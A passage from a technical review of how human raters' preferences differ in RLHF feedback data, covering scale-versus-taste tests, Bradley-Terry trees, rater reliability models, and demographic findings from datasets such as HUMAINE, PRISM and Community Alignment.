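| | Careful raters | Hurried raters with more error | Hurried raters with different tastes |
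|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 82% | 68% | 68% |
| C beats B | 68% | 61% | 75% |
| A beats C | 68% | 58% | 41% |
| Test of proportional log-worths | | 0.3 | 36.7 |

Sawtooth Software's *Statistical Testing*, a chapter of a market research textbook, explains how to carry out Swait and Louviere's test. The analyst fits three kinds of model to the two groups: a separate model for each, one pooled model for both, and a model with one set of log-worths that multiplies all of them by λ in the second group. The test then compares log-likelihoods:

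A = 2 × [separate models − proportional model]

B = 2 × [proportional model − pooled model]

A large A means that the groups differ in more than scale, and B is not tested. If A is small, a large B means that they differ in scale. With three answers, each statistic must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. For the hurried raters with more error, A is 0.3, B is 16.7 and the estimated λ is 0.50. The tree would split them from the careful raters, but the proportional model describes both groups well. For the hurried raters with different tastes, A is 36.7.

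The first test should have K − 1 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of parameters in one model, because the separate models have 2K parameters in total and the proportional model has K + 1. Sawtooth Software gives K + 1 degrees of freedom, which appears to be a mistake. With three answers, K is 2, so the test has one degree of freedom. Using K + 1, or three, would raise the threshold from 3.84 to 7.81 and miss some real differences in taste. With only two answers, K − 1 is zero, so the test can't be run.

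The same test works for a tree of features, where the restriction is that all feature weights shrink by the same factor. Like the earlier checks, it should use held-out raters. No test is needed when a preference reverses between leaves, because more error moves a probability towards 50% but never past it. In the *Germany's Next Topmodel* tree, for example, more error can't explain why Anni beats Anja 77% of the time in one leaf and 21% in another.

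Proportional log-worths are a strict requirement, since people can agree on the order of the answers and space them differently. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a study of random choice, tests a looser requirement, that in each of 17 choices the same option is the more likely pick for every participant, however strong their preferences are. The study overwhelmingly rejected even the best-fitting of the 131,072 (2¹⁷) possible patterns of such picks. This test needs several choices from each person on the same question, which RLHF datasets rarely have.

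### Groups that only look careless

Economists have also tried to estimate a separate scale for every individual. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010) fitted models with and without such scales to ten datasets, and the models with scales had the better BIC on all ten. This could mean that many apparent differences in taste are really differences in consistency.

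Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that this doesn't follow. The data determine only the product of scale and taste, so a model with random scales may fit better just because it allows a more flexible distribution of that product. Their example is a Danish study in which 2,197 people chose between routes with different travel times and costs. The log-likelihood improved by 1,121 when only the scale varied between people, and by up to 2,052 when the weights of time and cost varied instead. Adding a random scale to the model with the 2,052 gain improved the log-likelihood by only 3 more, which Hess and Rose attribute to simulation error because the two models are formally equivalent.

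Their objection doesn't apply when scale depends on something measured, as it does when an analyst compares the leaves of a tree. But they warn that unmeasured differences in taste can still look like differences in scale. Suppose no hurried rater is careless, but 78% of them have exactly the careful raters' preferences and 22% have the opposite ones. Together they would choose A over B 68% of the time, C over B 60% and A over C 60%. Halving the careful raters' log-odds would give almost the same percentages, so the test of proportional log-worths would rarely reject proportionality.

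### Models that estimate each rater's reliability

Several recent models for ranking AI systems build a reliability parameter into the Bradley-Terry formula. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use

P(judge k prefers i to j) = σ(γ_k(s_i − s_j))

where s_i is a score shared by all judges and γ_k is the judge's own scale. The judges in their experiments are language models, not people. In a panel of eight judges chosen to differ in quality, γ ranged from 0.05, which is close to random choice, to 3.5. In simulations where judges differed in this way, a standard Bradley-Terry model became more misleading as the data grew: its confidence intervals narrowed around biased scores and missed the true ones more often.

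The model can estimate γ only because it assumes that all judges share the same scores. If they don't, the model counts differences in taste as unreliability. For the hurried raters with different tastes in the table above, the proportional model estimates a λ of about 0.65, as if they agreed with the careful raters but made more mistakes. Xu and colleagues say that γ doesn't measure objective correctness. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes one true preference for each comparison and scores annotators by how often they record it, so people with minority tastes would also tend to get low scores.

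Other models describe careless raters differently. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that rater r makes a real judgement with probability q_r and otherwise flips a coin:

P(r prefers i to j) = q_r × π_i/(π_i + π_j) + (1 − q_r) × ½

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) compares the scale model with one in which raters sometimes record the opposite of their judgement. For choices between two answers, flipping 22% of judgements has the same effect as guessing 44% of the time. Both give the same percentages as the group in which 22% of raters have opposite preferences.

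Guessing and a low scale differ most on easy comparisons. Someone who guesses 44% of the time will choose an obviously bad answer in 22% of comparisons, however bad it is, while someone with a low scale rarely will. Guessing therefore doesn't shrink all log-odds equally, so if a dataset contains many obvious pairs, the test of proportional log-worths may show a difference in taste when one group only guesses more often.

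### Reading the question differently

Raters can also be careful and consistent but interpret the task differently. When asked which response is more helpful, one rater may look for the most information, another for emotional support and a third for practical advice. If older raters look for information more often and younger raters look for emotional support more often, a tree will split on age.

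Psychologists call the property that fails here measurement invariance. Meredith's 1993 definition, as given in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025), is

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where X is a response, ξ is the quantity that the test should measure, g is a person's group and F is the distribution of responses. Once we know ξ, the group should tell us nothing more about the response. For RLHF comparisons, this means that two raters with the same preferences should be equally likely to choose A, whichever group they belong to.

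An exam question shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. A maths question about cricket scores, for example, may be harder for pupils who don't know the game. Examiners can use Rasch trees to find such questions. The Rasch model includes each pupil's ability, so a tree doesn't split just because one group is better at maths. It splits only if the relative difficulty of the questions differs between groups, and the examiners can then rewrite or remove the questions responsible.

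Examiners can treat a split as a fault in the exam because they decided in advance that the exam should measure one ability. A Bradley-Terry tree, however, is meant to measure the differences between items. A change in log-worths may reflect a real difference in preference or a different reading of the instructions, and the tree has no separate measure of preference to show which it is.

Judgements of single answers provide a little more information. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies Rasch models to people and language models that label hate speech, separating each rater's general severity from their severity on particular questions. The largest disagreements suggested that language models read the more severe questions more literally than people did, but applied the overall label "hate speech" more broadly. Treating the language models as just stricter or more lenient would have missed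 this difference.

A developer's next step depends on why the groups of raters disagree. If they want different answers, the developer might train a model to adapt to each user. If they understood the instructions differently, clearer instructions may be enough.

### Answers with no stable preference behind them

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on public opinion research to argue that some responses in RLHF data don't reflect a preference at all. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Other people form a preference while answering, and their choice depends on what the wording brings to mind.

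They looked for such responses in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They counted two ratings by the same person as inconsistent if the prompts were very similar and the ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater may have had good reason to score the answers differently. The clearest evidence comes from 44 pairs with the same prompt, answer and model. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 pairs reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot. But these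 pairs were selected because their ratings differed, so they don't show how often people rate identical answers differently.

PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered the same request in different words, and 17% of people's ratings within these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

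Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how much each person's ratings varied within a topic, compared with random sets of the same person's ratings. The half of raters with less variation rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. To see whether this affected majority labels, they repeatedly drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters changed the label of 18.6% of prompts.

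The headline figure of 18.7% probably combines two results. An appendix reports that 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms flipped when the panels contained only consistent raters, and 11 flipped when they contained only inconsistent ones, which makes 28 in total. Removing the inconsistent raters alone would therefore flip about 11% of prompts. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. Prompts on one topic can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from dangerous ones may count as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether filtering these raters out would improve a reward model is still an open question.

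Demographics barely predicted how inconsistent the 97 PluriHarms raters were. None of the effects of ethnicity, gender, age, education, income or politics was significant at the 5% level, though 97 people are too few to rule out small differences. About half of the variance the model left unexplained was between topics, and 11% was between people. If this holds for other data, a Bradley-Terry tree's split on age or politics is unlikely to come only from one group having less stable preferences. The tree also couldn't find the raters with unstable answers, because no recorded characteristic would identify them.

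### Judgements that change with the rater's state

A rater's preferences may also change during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for shifts caused by stress, fatigue or distressing material. Their model lets the reward depend on the rater's state s:

P(A beats B in state s) = σ(r(x, A | s) − r(x, B | s))

As an illustration, they suppose that 20% of comparisons come from raters under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. The pooled probability of choosing that kind of answer then shifts by 0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points. More data won't remove the shift unless strained raters err in different directions. They suspect people under strain prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

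If one contractor employs all the raters in a country and gives them more distressing material, the tree may split on country, and the split could look like a cultural difference. Grouping the raters by contractor in the test doesn't help if each country has only one contractor.

The audit checks for preferences that drift within a working session, change after a run of distressing prompts, or shift for many raters at once when the company changes its guidelines. An analyst could test for some of these patterns with a tree by adding time in session and recent exposure to distressing prompts to the splitting variables. A split on time in session would suggest that the rater's state affects their choices, if early and late prompts are similar.

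So far this is only a hypothesis. Most of the evidence that such work causes distress comes from content moderation, not from comparing answers. The planned pilot study examines the emotional style of three versions of the language model Tulu 3, not raters' choices, so it can't show whether strained people choose differently. This is especially so because another language model, GPT-4o, judged the new comparisons used to train Tulu 3.

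### Checks that separate the explanations

Several of these explanations lead to different predictions for new comparisons. The table uses the earlier example of hurried raters who choose A over B 68% of the time. The last column shows an obvious pair, for which 99% of careful raters choose the better answer.

| Why 68% choose A | Same choice when the pair is repeated | Same choice when it is repeated in swapped order | Choose the better answer in an obvious pair |
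|---|---|---|---|
| They care less about the difference between A and B | 56% | 56% | 99% |
| Their log-odds are halved by error | 56% | 56% | 91% |
| They guess 44% of the time | 56% | 56% | 78% |
| They click the first answer 44% of the time | 66% | 47% | 78% |
| 22% of them have the opposite taste | 70% | 70% | 99% |

The 56% and 70% come from the formula p² + (1 − p)², used earlier for agreement between contractors. Here p is 68% if all the raters are alike. It is 82% in a mixture of opposite tastes, because each rater in the mixture is as consistent as a careful rater. These figures assume that raters don't remember their first choice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest putting at least 20 other items between repeats, or showing the repeats in another session.

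Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items and collecting at least 15–20 repeats from each person. For someone who makes 67 comparisons, 5% is only about three repeats. Even with 20 repeats, the estimate of one person's consistency could easily be off by 20 percentage points. But three repeats from each of 200 raters are enough to compare groups. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget.

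Checking for order effects requires no repeated comparisons if the dataset records which answer came first. Raters who click the first answer regardless of content 44% of the time would choose A in 90% of comparisons when it comes first and 46% when it comes second. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which people rated how similar two answers were, combined this check with a repeat check by showing pairs again after a delay in reversed order. The ratings were very stable, which suggests that neither memory lapses nor order effects had much influence. If the ratings had changed, the researchers couldn't have told which was responsible. The study also included pairs of identical answers as an attention check, and 46 of 48 judgements gave them the highest similarity score.

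Neither check detects a different reading of the question, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently. To test for this, researchers can randomly give half of each group a more precise question and see whether the difference between the groups shrinks. They should also give the original wording to new raters for comparison, as in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026). In that study, average probability judgements from 30 new participants who saw the original wording correlated at 0.98 with the original averages. For another 30 participants who saw slightly different wording, the correlation was 0.97, so the change in wording hardly mattered.

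Such a test would need about 1,100 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting the change if a more precise question completely removed the 14-point gap between careful and hurried raters. The result can also be ambiguous. Two groups may agree about which answer is more informative but disagree about whether they want information, and someone may read "helpful" as "comforting" because they value comfort. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore suggest also interviewing 10–20 raters about how they understood the instructions and reached their judgements.

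## What rater characteristics reveal in existing feedback data

All these checks start from a split, and a tree can split raters only on recorded characteristics. If disagreement doesn't follow age, country or any other recorded characteristic, the tree will leave everyone in one group, however much they disagree. Studies conflict on how closely disagreement follows these characteristics, partly because some asked people to choose between answers and others asked them to rate single texts.

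### Age groups in HUMAINE

The clearest evidence that choices follow a rater characteristic comes from HUMAINE, whose hierarchical model appeared earlier as the main alternative to a tree. Petrova and colleagues at the recruitment platform Prolific paid 23,404 of its participants in the United States and Britain to talk to two anonymous models side by side. Each conversation had at least three turns, with a median of six. Participants then picked the better model or declared a tie, separately for overall quality, task performance, communication style, fluidity of the interaction, and trust and safety. This gave 119,890 judgements of 28 models, or about 24,000 comparisons with five judgements each.

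The 22 demographic groups consist of three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three American and five British political groups. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, came first among Americans aged 18–34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 or over. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did best with older participants.

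A shift of 2.8 places could be partly due to chance, because ranks are sensitive when models are close, and Petrova and colleagues note that many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable. If ten models were equally good, their ranks in two independent samples would differ by an average of 3.3 places by chance. The contrast between age and the other characteristics is more informative, because the groups all have similar numbers of comparisons and chance should therefore move their ranks in the raw votes by similar amounts. However, partial pooling probably makes the contrast sharper than it is in the raw votes.

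Participants aged 55 or over also declared ties on overall quality more often (12.5%) than those aged 18–34 (9.7%). Each age group made at least 3,700 comparisons, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If all the models were equally good, these rates would correspond to values of 0.29 and 0.21 for ν, the tie parameter in Davidson's model. A tree that estimates ν could therefore split on age because of this difference alone. The choice of model pairs may also partly explain the difference, because HUMAINE's software chose pairs separately for each group and some groups may have seen more closely matched models.

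The wording of the question affected how often participants declared a tie much more than their age did. They declared a tie 65% of the time on trust and safety, but only 10% of the time on overall quality. On task performance, ties rose from 32% in the youngest group to 39% in the oldest, while on communication style they stayed between 17% and 20% across age groups. A tree fitted to the trust and safety votes would have few wins and losses to learn from.

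HUMAINE covers only two countries, and it didn't balance its sample by gender, education or income. Some of the age difference may come from the topics participants chose. Petrova and colleagues built HUMAINE to rank models. Each vote compares two whole conversations, so the votes are poorly suited to training a reward model to score single answers.

### Answers too similar to show a disagreement

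In a dataset meant for training, raters can disagree only about the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that mentions their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, the raters' choices between them won't show this disagreement.

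To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, with four answers to each. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers chose the other three to express different values. Most sets varied along one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

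People's scores varied widely within every country, but the five countries had similar distributions. If that holds for RLHF data, a tree that splits on country would miss most disagreement about values. However, the spread within countries is partly noise. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned these two scales, roughly seven per scale, and the scores exclude prompts where someone chose the default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, which leaves a typical American with fewer than three scored answers per scale. Someone with no leaning who picks randomly among the three non-default answers on three prompts would get an unbalanced score 74% of the time.

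The share of people who chose the default answer varied widely by country: 61% in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. With 3,000 people in each country, a tree that treated the default as an item would certainly split on country. The reason for the difference is less clear. Indians may have different tastes, but translation may also have affected their choices. Professional translators translated the English answers into four other languages, and half of the Indian participants read them in Hindi.

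The 21 language models in the study varied much less than the people. In English, their answers nearly always leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Among sets of four answers drawn independently from the same model, only 15% contained a traditional answer and 30% contained one with survival values. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, didn't reliably make the answers more varied.

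They then asked a single model to write all four answers at once and make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% and the share with a survival-values answer to 53%.

The share of comparisons that offer a traditional answer could have a large effect on a tree, even if the raters' preferences stay the same. Suppose that one group of raters picks the traditional answer 60% of the time when there is one, another group picks it 50% of the time, and each group makes 1,000 comparisons. If only 15% of the comparisons offer a traditional answer, the expected difference gives a test statistic of 3.0, which is below the threshold of 3.84. If 60% of them do, the statistic is 12.1.

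A training experiment supports this argument. The researchers had GPT-4o choose answers to PRISM prompts according to one value at a time, such as traditional over secular, and then trained Llama models on these choices. When trained to favour traditional values using the original PRISM answers, which came from 21 models, a small Llama model beat its untrained version 56% of the time. When trained on answers written to differ, it won 81% of the time. Because GPT-4o made both the training choices and the final judgements, the experiment shows that similar answers make a preference hard to learn, but not how strongly people hold such preferences.

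The Community Alignment dataset uses this method with real raters. Its raters made 233,319 choices, 66% of them in languages other than English. They saw three deliberately different answers and one default answer at the first turn of a conversation, and four different answers at later turns. Each choice among four answers counts as one comparison in the dataset, and a Plackett-Luce tree can handle these four-way choices directly.

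However, deliberately varied answers reveal disagreements that people would have if a model offered them the choice, so a tree fitted to comparisons of these answers will probably make users look more divided than they are about the answers they normally get.

### What PRISM's raters asked about and preferred

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records much more about each person. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and include samples matched to the American and British censuses by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two on any subject, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100.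 The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings.

PRISM shows that people's characteristics affect what they ask. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted who raised them. After they accounted for the type of conversation, 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 1% level, about eleven times as many as chance would produce. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did. This makes it more plausible that differences in topic explain part of HUMAINE's age effect. But people with very different backgrounds also asked many of the same questions. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked "Does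 God exist?" Even when the question was the same, people still disagreed about the answers.

The model rankings also differed between regions. Among the 21 models, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Chance could explain a good part of these differences. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the results were too noisy to show a clear order among the top ten models. Outside the two census samples, about 900 people represent all the other regions, so each regional ranking comes from a fairly small group.

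An analyst can turn PRISM's ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated of two answers as the winner. This removes differences in how generously people use the slider. Raj's study of PRISM could link only those differences to a demographic characteristic.

### Learning from individuals in PRISM-X

If personal tastes differ a lot, a model trained on someone's own ratings should suit that person much better than one trained on everyone's. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inviting the original PRISM participants back about two years later. The 530 who returned, from 52 countries, talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. The first was the generic model. The second was trained further on the pooled PRISM data. The third was trained on the same data, with a small set of numbers learned for each person. The fourth received a written profile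 of the participant in its prompt.

| Version of Llama | Chosen first after one answer | Rating compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM, with individual adjustments | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled PRISM data | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a profile of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the pooled data. The version with individual adjustments beat the next-best version by 0.113 in log-odds, so it would win about 53% of direct choices between the two. The difference was barely significant before correction for multiple tests (p = 0.045) and just missed the threshold afterwards (p = 0.054). On the 100-point rating scale, individual adjustments added only 1.5 points.

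Such a small gain doesn't prove that people have nearly the same tastes. The median PRISM participant had made only 19 comparisons, which are few to learn from. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model may already adapt to people through what they ask, since a question about prayer, for example, is a clue to who is asking. Still, if learning from someone's own past choices helps this little, a tree that splits raters only by age and country is unlikely to help more with the same amount of data.

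Giving a model a written profile of the participant did not improve its ratings, and a profile with only demographic details lowered them. Answers from models given only demographic details had a mean rating of 52 out of 100. The mean was 59 when the profile also summarised the participant's stated preferences and past conversations, and the generic model's rating works out at about 59 as well. Length explains much of this. First answers averaged 262 characters from the prompted models, 306 from the generic model and 355 from the two trained versions, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. When models are compared, a preference for longer answers can therefore look like a preference for personalisation.

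PRISM-X also suggests a limit on how much any rater characteristic could explain. Participants rated and ranked the four models after each set of conversations, and their highest-rated model was also their top-ranked one in only 68.8% of cases. No rater characteristic can predict this kind of inconsistency within a single sitting.

### Individual history against demographics

The strongest evidence against using demographic characteristics comes from ratings of single texts. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans gave 147,297 ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The texts included tweets, Reddit comments, emails and chatbot conversations. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict the rating a particular person gave. One version received only the text, and the others also received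 the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

For new texts rated by familiar raters, demographic details improved the predictions a little, and the rater's identification number improved them much more. Adding the demographic details to the number did not improve the predictions further. For new raters, the details made almost no difference.

Orlikowski and colleagues then worked out why demographic details had helped with familiar raters. They compared people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data with people who shared a common combination. Most of the gain came from the people with unique combinations, so the model had apparently learned to recognise individuals. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, those details identify her as well as an ID number would.

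A tree can make the same mistake if it has many covariates and small leaves. A leaf with eight raters, like the one for students who speak good Italian and Spanish, may describe those eight people better than speakers of the two languages in general. Only a test on held-out raters would reveal this, because the leaf would still accurately predict new choices by the same eight people.

The results don't transfer directly to RLHF comparisons. An identification number helps a model learn how readily a rater finds texts offensive, but this general tendency cancels when the rater compares two texts. The advantage of using a rater's history could therefore be smaller for comparisons. The failure of demographics is harder to attribute to the rating format, because demographic details could have helped by predicting either general severity or specific tastes, and with new raters they did neither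 to any useful extent.

Other studies have had different results. Orlikowski and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographic details improved predictions and rater IDs made them worse. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite evidence that demographic effects are strongest when a text concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments. If this also holds for language models' answers, fitting one tree to all prompts will dilute the difference between groups, and splitting by prompt topic first could reveal it.

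### Disagreement that comes from the prompt or the style

Much disagreement may have little to do with who the raters are. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied pairs of answers that several people had compared. They sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories within four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and annotation errors. Most disagreements came from underspecified tasks and response style.

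When a user requests "a short summary", for example, raters have to guess whether 50 or 200 words would be too long, and the same rater may guess differently on the next prompt. As with different readings of "helpful", a tree will detect this only if the guesses differ consistently between groups. Style is a better candidate, since someone who dislikes bullet points probably dislikes them in many answers. It is also easy to measure, so it suits a tree of features.

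Stylistic features may explain only a small part of what people like. Kirk and colleagues predicted PRISM ratings from features such as length, line breaks, numbered lists and refusals, and these explained 6% of the variance. This figure describes how the features affect ratings on average. If one group of raters liked lists and another disliked them, their preferences would cancel out and not show up in it.

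### How groups can differ when characteristics predict little

HUMAINE's age differences are compatible with the weak predictions in *Beyond Demographics*, because age groups can differ in their average preferences even when age barely helps predict an individual's choice. Suppose younger raters choose answer A over answer B 55% of the time and older raters choose it 45% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons from each group, the test statistic is 20, so a tree would split on age. If A and B were models on a leaderboard, they would swap places between the two groups. But age would explain only 1% of the variance in choices, and knowing it would lower the reward-model loss only from 0.693 to 0.688.

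A leaderboard like HUMAINE averages over thousands of people, so it can detect small differences between groups, while a model that predicts individual ratings also has to deal with all the variation within each group. The group average could matter to a company deciding which model to offer older customers. Demographic characteristics will usually add little when a reward model has to predict individual choices.

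People's choices between answers deserve more weight here than their ratings of tweets or emails, and these choices do show some group differences. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) found significant demographic differences in which language-model answers to dilemmas people preferred. It also identified wording that predicted the differences between groups, such as tentative phrasing and verbs that convey power. A developer could use features like these directly in a tree and would learn more from them than from a list of model ranks.

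The studies suggest that a tree fitted to a large RLHF dataset would probably find some splits, most likely on age, but that these would explain a small share of the disagreement between raters. The evidence for age comes mainly from one study in two countries, and nobody seems to have tested for an age effect in data collected to train a reward model.

### Values, expertise and experience with AI

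Demographics are easy to record, but other characteristics may be more closely related to raters' preferences. Wang and colleagues found that people's empathy was also associated with which answers to dilemmas they chose. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study of sexist and misogynistic texts in which attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics did.

Asking people directly what they want from a language model has worked less well. Before their first conversation, PRISM's participants rated the importance of properties such as factuality, fluency, creativity and reflecting their values. Nearly everyone wanted factual and fluent answers, so these two ratings can't separate people into groups. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values (mean 54 out of 100, standard deviation 26). But the importance people gave a property was only weakly correlated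 with how much they said it influenced their later choices.

Stated preferences are at least stable. When PRISM-X participants saw the instructions they had written for an ideal AI two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted. An analyst could sort such statements into categories and use them as covariates, but whether they predict choices is a separate question.

Experience with AI changes much faster. Only 5.3% of the returning participants had used language models daily in 2023, compared with 32.3% in 2025, and 76% used them more often than before. If a tree had split on frequency of use in 2023, many of these participants would have belonged in a different leaf two years later. PRISM's survey could be used to test whether experience affects preferences, but the published analyses concentrate on demographics, topics and personalisation. Experience could also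 explain some of HUMAINE's age effect if older participants used language models less.

Expertise may be the most important rater characteristic missing from existing feedback data. A doctor and a patient can disagree about a medical answer because only the doctor notices an error. Education is a poor substitute for expertise, since a degree in history doesn't help anyone judge a drug dose. To test whether expertise explains disagreements, a dataset would need to record how much each rater knows about the subject of each prompt, so the covariate would depend on both the rater and the prompt.

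### What public datasets record about raters

Many widely used preference datasets can't be used to fit a Bradley-Terry tree, because they don't record who made each choice. The table includes one dataset of safety ratings, DICES, because nearly all of its raters judged the same conversations.

| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Recorded about each rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | Pairs of answers | 115 | Nothing that links a choice to a rater |
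| Reddit TL;DR | Pairs of summaries | 76 | Identification number |
| PRISM | Single answers, rated 1–100 | 1,500 | Demographics, religion, English proficiency, use of AI, stated values and preferences |
| Community Alignment | Sets of four answers | 3,603 | Country, age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics |
| HUMAINE | Pairs of conversations | 23,404 | Country, age, ethnicity, politics |
| DICES-350 | Safety of single conversations | 104 | Age, gender, race, education |

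Even without covariates, analysts can use rater IDs to look for groups of raters who choose alike. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) did this with 21 raters from Reddit TL;DR in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*. A single reward model correctly predicted 52.1% of the raters' choices, and separate models for two groups of raters correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much the raters differ.

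A tree also may not be able to use a characteristic that a dataset records. Community Alignment has only about 270 raters aged 55 or over (8% of the total), because many older people struggled with the software and needed help by video call. All raters had to know some English, and most had a university education. Between 16% and 31% of raters in each country said they didn't think of themselves in terms of left and right, so the analyst would have to treat them as a separate political category or leave them out.

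Community Alignment is still the best training dataset for a first tree. It has several covariates, answers that differ enough to reveal disagreement, and 2,582 sets of answers that at least ten people judged. Raters who judged the same set saw the same prompt and answers, so the main alternative explanation for HUMAINE's age effect doesn't apply there. A split on country would be hard to interpret, because raters in different countries mostly read different languages. A split on age, education or politics within one country would be much easier to interpret.

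## Disagreement that no recorded characteristic explains

Age, education and politics predict individual choices so weakly that most of the disagreement in a dataset like Community Alignment will probably remain inside the leaves of any tree. Statisticians use the term "hidden heterogeneity" for differences that no recorded covariate explains. A leaf with a lot of hidden heterogeneity can still look like a group of people with no preferences.

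Suppose half of the raters in a leaf prefer direct answers and choose a direct answer A over a hedged answer B 80% of the time. The other half prefer hedged answers and choose A 20% of the time. A then wins 50% of all comparisons, so the leaf's model gives the two answers equal scores. Raters who tossed a coin each time would produce the same result, and adding more raters would only bring A's share of wins closer to 50%.

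A covariate that is only loosely related to the two types does little to separate them. If 60% of younger raters and 40% of older raters like direct answers, A wins 56% of the time among younger raters and 44% among older ones. With enough raters, the tree will split on age, but both leaves will still contain both types, and the split will account for only 4% of the variance in how often individual raters choose A.

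### What repeated choices reveal

The repeat check described earlier can also distinguish a mix of the two types from raters who choose at random. Raters of either type give the same answer both times with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, compared with 50% for random choice. About 60 raters who each repeat one comparison would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a general formula. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let τ be the variance between raters in their long-run averages. They call τ persistent disagreement and prove that

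disagreement between different raters − disagreement within the same rater = τ/2

In the example, two different raters disagree 50% of the time and a rater disagrees with themselves 32% of the time. The gap of 18 percentage points gives τ = 0.36, the variance between raters who average +0.6 and raters who average −0.6.

Exact repeats aren't always necessary, because many raters compare a direct answer with a hedged one on several different prompts. If each rater makes ten such comparisons, about a quarter of coin-tossers will choose the direct answer exactly five times, compared with only 3% of raters in the two hidden types. The correlation among each rater's choices, which causes false splits when a test ignores it, is useful evidence of hidden types here.

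Persistent disagreement can arise even when raters want the same thing. If half of the raters choose A 90% of the time and the rest choose it 60% of the time, τ is 0.09, although everyone prefers A. A rater who misunderstands the instructions in the same way every time also adds to τ. Saravanan and colleagues say that they don't treat all persistent disagreement as a meaningful difference in values.

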